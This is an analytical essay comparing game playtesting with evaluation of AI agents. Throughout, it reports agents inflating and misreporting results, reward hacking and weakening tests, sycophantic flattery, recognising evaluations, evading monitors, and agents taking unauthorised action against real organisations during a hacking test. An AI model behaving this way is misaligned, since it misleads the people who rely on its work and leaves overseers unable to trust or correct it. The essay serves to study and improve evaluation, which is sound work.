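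Hiding the purpose of a test is difficult. Most of the engineering students, for example, guessed what their experiment was about. But unlike people who study human players, evaluators of AI can give the same agent the same task hundreds of times without it remembering earlier attempts. They can therefore compare its results on two versions of the task, one with obvious signs of a test and one that looks like ordinary work.

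Suppose an agent takes a forbidden shortcut in 2% of the obvious tests and 6% of the disguised ones. The evaluators would need about 370 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they detect it, the obvious tests understated how often the agent takes the shortcut. If they find no difference, the agent may behave consistently, or it may have recognized the disguised tests as tests. Real files, ordinary accounts and plausible interruptions make the second explanation less likely, but the evaluators can't rule it out from the scores alone.

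### When looking competent is not enough

A game character only needs to seem intelligent. *Halo*'s tougher enemies impressed players more, and those players didn't care whether the enemies' decisions had improved. An agent that does real work is different because its employer has to deal with the results. A convincing report on a failed experiment is worse than a clumsy one because people are more likely to act on it.

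In Owen and Bye's study, two AI agents wrote reports that made their work look considerably better than it was. Each agent had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to improve on a strong existing method for training a language model. Fable 5 made no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human researchers' gain, after the evaluators allowed for its slower training and excluded results it had obtained improperly.

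The agents had inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs. Scores vary slightly by chance between such runs, so an agent that repeats a useless method often enough will eventually get a good score. If the standard deviation is one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the method's true level. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both reports also described the agents' methods at length without making clear that the methods contributed little or already existed.

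Owen and Bye aren't sure how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion, but the consequence for an employer is similar. Bad work can also look good without any sign of cheating. In one of Hong and colleagues' tasks, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of the tested models' output that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A reader who judged only whether this resembled a researcher's conclusion might have accepted it.

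Believability is therefore the wrong target for an agent that does real work, and training for it could make matters worse. If reviewers reward reports that sound competent, an agent can raise its score by improving either the work or the report, and the report is often easier to improve. Believability remains a sensible target for game characters and for models that stand in for people in research. It is also worth measuring as a danger, because a model that can pass as a person could help someone deceive people on a large scale, as Jones and Bergen point out.

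A good reply to this argument is that perhaps evaluators should reward agents for seeming sensible, because people can supervise an agent better if they can follow what it is doing. If an agent states its plan, works in recognisable steps and explains any change of direction, people have a chance to stop it before it does damage. Unexplained changes are as hard to make sense of as the hidden moods and plans that Bungie removed from its enemies.

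The training experiment supports part of this reply. The evaluators discovered the repeated runs by checking the results and reading the transcripts, in which the agents had recorded their reasoning. Without those records, the inflated scores would have been much harder to explain. But the reports were easy to follow and still misleading, so a well-written summary is no substitute for being able to trace how the agents reached their results. Even transcripts may become less useful if developers train agents in ways that discourage candid remarks, since an agent could learn to continue the behaviour without mentioning it.

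Evaluators can test whether an agent's explanation helps reviewers by giving them a mixture of sound work and work with known faults. Half of the reviewers see the work and a plain record of what the agent did, and the other half also see the agent's explanation. Suppose reviewers without the explanation approve 80% of the sound work and 40% of the faulty work, while those with it approve 95% and 70%. The reviewers who see the explanation accept more of the sound work and would probably say in a survey that they liked having it, but they catch 30% of the faulty work instead of 60%. If half of the work is faulty, their decisions are right 62.5% of the time, compared with 70% for reviewers who don't see the explanation.

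## Which lessons about telemetry and exploit-finding carry over to open-ended AI agents

An AI company can record how millions of people use its models, much as a game studio records play, and the records can mislead it in similar ways. In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update that had done well in its tests and that users seemed to like.

### An update that users liked

OpenAI finished releasing the update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. As well as flattering people, the model fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

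In OpenAI's tests before the release, the updated model generally did well on fixed sets of questions, though none of these sets tracked sycophancy. The small number of users who tried it in live comparisons seemed to like it. Some of the experienced staff who spent time talking to it said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave the good numbers more weight than the testers' unease and released the update. Two days later, it changed the model's instructions to limit the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

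The live comparison was a weaker check than it looked. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards it used in training, and it also used such ratings, among other measures, to judge live comparisons. A model that had learned to win approval by agreeing with people would do well on them. The ratings reward and several other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

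A studio makes a similar mistake if it keeps a clingy companion because retention has risen, even though playtesters find him manipulative. Retention measures what players do in the short term, while the testers may be reacting to something that will only bother players later. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

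This doesn't mean testers should have a veto. OpenAI describes one case in which they were right, but doesn't say how often they had doubts about updates that turned out well. Some testers were worried about the model's tone and style, but nobody had explicitly named sycophancy. An objection this vague is a better reason to investigate than to cancel a release. OpenAI could have collected the conversations that bothered the testers, worked out what they had in common, and tested the old and new versions for it. The company later promised to test for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and block releases for bad behaviour even when the metrics look good.

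### What logs of agents show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses logs to study how much freedom people give Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users let it work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it about 750 times. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users, so approving fewer actions doesn't necessarily mean they had stopped paying attention. Anthropic interprets this to mean that beginners check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

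Other explanations also fit the data. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some people may have changed the setting once they knew the product. People who disliked giving up control may have quit before their 750th session, just as players who dislike a companion quit a game. Following the same people from their first session would show how much individual users changed.

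People most often interrupted the agent to give it a correction or missing technical information (32% of cases). In 7% of cases, they had already received enough help to carry on alone, so an interruption isn't necessarily a complaint, either.

Privacy limits how far researchers can investigate such questions. Microsoft's TRUE system let game researchers go from an odd number in a log to a video of the player. Anthropic's researchers had a language model classify the records and couldn't inspect the underlying data themselves. Their system also hid kinds of task that only a few customers performed. This protects customers, but someone looking for exploits often needs to see rare behaviour.

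The researchers knew even less about agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. They could examine single actions but couldn't reliably join them into sessions. In a sample of nearly a million actions, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Some of the riskiest actions looked like data theft, but Anthropic believes that many of these were security tests. It also couldn't tell whether the financial trades that agents ordered had taken place. A studio rarely has these problems, because it can label its own test sessions and record what happens in its game.

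Researchers can read whole conversations when programmers publish them. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects, including sessions from a public dataset called *SWE-chat*. They used a language model to find cases where an agent did something the programmer objected to, and it flagged 29,896. A second pass checked each case against the conversation and rejected nearly half, leaving 16,118. Some of the rejected cases involved behaviour that the model had counted as a fault but the programmer hadn't minded. Others could not be judged without files that were missing from the log. Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining cases and accepted 93%.

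In about 90% of the cases, the only harm to the programmer was wasted effort or lost trust. The agent did easily reversible damage in 1,361 cases and hard-to-reverse damage in 11. These counts are rough because the model's severity classifications matched the experts' only 64% of the time.

The study also misses every problem that programmers didn't notice or mention. If an agent wrongly reported that its program worked and the programmer believed it, the log would contain no objection. Inaccurate reports made up a growing share of the cases over time, but the overall rate of problems was falling, so agents weren't necessarily giving inaccurate reports more often.

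Changes to a product can also make old and new logs hard to compare. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automated check was due to replace users' approval of each action as the default on several plans in late October 2026. Any later rise in sessions run without human approval will be partly due to the new default, not just greater trust in the agent.

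### Agents that pass the test without doing the job

OpenAI's boat-racing agent scored well by circling a lagoon instead of finishing the race, which researchers call reward hacking. Coding agents can do this too when developers judge their work by automatic tests, by passing the tests without doing the intended work.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured it with two sets of tests for each of 30 programming tasks. The agent could see the first set, which checked each feature separately. The second set was hidden and checked whether the features worked together. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group some results, while a hidden test might do both at once. The written instructions covered everything in the hidden tests, so a correct program should have passed both sets.

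The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but failed many of the hidden ones. Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests, depending on how the researchers organised its repeated attempts. The gap tended to be larger for bigger programs, though size predicted it only roughly. The gap's 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000.

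Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too broad. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had just memorised the test inputs, which clearly counts. But an agent can also build two features in good faith and fail to make them work together, as human programmers often do. The gap is better described as the amount by which the visible tests overstate the quality of the work, whatever the cause.

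Other evaluators examine what the agent did, and how often they find cheating varies widely between tasks. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 cheated in every run of one task. Cheating was more than 43 times as common in one group of tasks as in another. METR suggests this may be because o3 could see the entire scoring program in the group with more cheating, but those tasks may also have been harder. By 2026, METR had found cheating in 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks, according to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*.

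Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that all three commercial coding agents they tested sometimes cheated, even on problems with unambiguous instructions. Some of the more capable models cheated less, but the researchers warn that models may simply have shifted to cheating on harder problems. A game studio could be misled in the same way if it tested every new goalie only against last year's trick shots.

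The rates also depend on what counts as cheating. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes an analysis by the software company Cursor of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max to solve programming problems. A second model classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Retrieval on that scale makes the results nearly useless as a measure of skill, but in ordinary work an employer might be pleased that the agent had found an existing solution.

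How evaluators count runs in which an agent cheated can greatly change a result. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software task, measured by how long a human would need, at which GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds half the time. The estimate depended on how METR counted the runs in which it had detected cheating.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
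| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Leaving out the runs with cheating removes all the data on several of the longest tasks. METR didn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

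When EA's test agent discovers a shot that always beats the goalie, the designers fix the goalie and have no reason to worry about the agent. Evaluators who find a coding agent exploiting a test need to fix the test and also ask whether the agent would take similar shortcuts in real work. Rogero reports that nearly 2% of sessions in the SWE-chat logs contained severe cases of agents misreporting success or weakening the checks on their work. These were ordinary sessions with real users, so the problem also occurs outside tests.

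### Automated auditing

Evaluators can't read every record of what agents do, so they often have a language model search the records for misconduct. This resembles automated playtesting, but cheating is harder to recognise than a crash. Whether an action counts as cheating depends on the task's rules and sometimes on what the task's author intended.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated monitor when it tested models' hacking skills. The models had to find a hidden string of characters without leaving the permitted systems or breaking other rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

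AISI treats its cheating rates as lower limits because the monitor may have missed some cases. It estimated how many using examples that people had identified by hand. Like planted bugs in games, these examples cover only known kinds of fault. Asking the models wasn't a reliable alternative, because they didn't consistently report what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

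Missed cases also weaken the evidence from a clean audit. If a perfect monitor finds no cheating in 30,000 realistic runs, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.01% on the rate of cheating. If the monitor catches only half of all cases, the limit doubles to 0.02%. This assumes the monitor misses cases at random. If it mostly misses cheating that the agent has concealed, a clean audit provides very little evidence about the most worrying behaviour.

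Developers of playtesting software have rarely had to consider concealment. A computer-controlled guard who gets stuck behind a cart does nothing to hide it, but some AI agents have tried to cover up what they did. Auditors therefore need to test the monitor as well as the agent. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But METR thinks the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. A model's nearest equivalent to those notes is its written reasoning, so METR concluded that the models of the time would find it very hard to defeat the monitors.

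### Being right every time

One visible blunder, such as walking into a wall, can make a player stop believing in a guard who has behaved sensibly for an hour. Average performance is a poor measure of the risk from a single mistake, both for game characters and for agents that work without supervision.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs that aren't steaming in a picture. The questions came in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. They averaged 86% on consistency, which required a model to answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each.

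If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time. The models did better than that because their mistakes were concentrated on certain questions. On average across the 18 models in the study, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions a model always got wrong, and the other half from questions it got wrong only some of the time.

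Evaluators therefore need to repeat questions to catch occasional mistakes, and vary them to find versions that a model always gets wrong. Failing one variant was only weakly related to failing the others, so a model that answers one version correctly a hundred times may still fail another.

Models that score similarly on single tries can differ greatly in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries, but 29 points behind when all 16 answers had to be right.

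Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and the models answered them without tools, so the 86% doesn't measure how often models fail in everyday use. People got 90.8% of the original questions right on one try, which is lower than the best models' scores. They didn't answer the variants, so the study doesn't show whether people are more consistent than models.

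How consistent an agent needs to be depends on what happens to its mistakes. An agent that issues refunds unsupervised should be right every time, but occasional errors matter much less if someone checks each result. Mistakes can also be harder to notice than in a game. A player sees a guard walk into a wall, but a company may not discover a wrong refund for months, and will keep trusting the agent in the meantime.

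### What depends on being in a game

Automated playtesting relies on being able to restart the game. The agents that explored Gordillo and colleagues' map restarted every minute, and nothing they did had any effect outside the game. Evaluators can usually reset an AI agent's test environment too, but a reset doesn't undo anything the agent does outside that environment.

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual transfers of data out of its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that agents in a test of hacking skills had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. This happened in 10 of the 122 runs of one challenge, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. AISI had given the agents access to the internet and turned off some safety filters, so the rate doesn't apply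 to ordinary products. The incident shows that testing an agent can itself cause harm, which is rarely a concern when testing a computer-controlled goalie.

Games also limit what a player can do. EA's test agent had only a human player's controls, so the researchers could tell when it had found a new kind of shot. A coding agent can write almost any program, and nobody can calculate what share of its possible actions a test has covered. Developers can reduce this problem by limiting what the agent may do. Anthropic estimated that 80% of the actions in its sample came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval.

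A game studio can tolerate rare failures because most do little harm, such as a guard falling through the floor. Suppose AI agents take a million actions, 0.8% of them are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, and one in 1,000 irreversible actions is a mistake. The agents will then make eight irreversible mistakes, which would be a disaster if each one deleted a customer database.

Random sampling is also an inefficient way to check for such mistakes. By the rule of three, evaluators would need to see about 3,000 irreversible actions without a mistake to show that the mistake rate is below one in 1,000. Finding that many would take about 375,000 randomly chosen actions. It makes more sense to build tests around the irreversible actions, using copies of the real systems.

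Unlike a conventional game character, an agent may recognise the copy as a test and behave differently. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment. A partial solution is to give the agent real work but hold back its irreversible actions until someone approves them. The log then shows what the agent would have done, and its mistakes don't take effect. This doesn't work for decisions that can't wait, or if reviewers start approving everything out of habit.

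Fixing problems after release carries over better than most of these conditions, because a company can replace a model quickly. Epic corrected Darth Vader's swearing in half an hour, and OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day. But OpenAI couldn't undo any bad decisions people had already made on the model's advice, and replacing an agent doesn't unsend its emails.

How much damage people can undo depends largely on what they prepared beforehand. Programmers usually keep earlier versions of their files, which may be one reason so little of the damage in Tang and colleagues' study was hard to reverse. Companies whose agents handle payments or customers' messages would need to create similar protection, for example by delaying large payments long enough for someone to cancel them.
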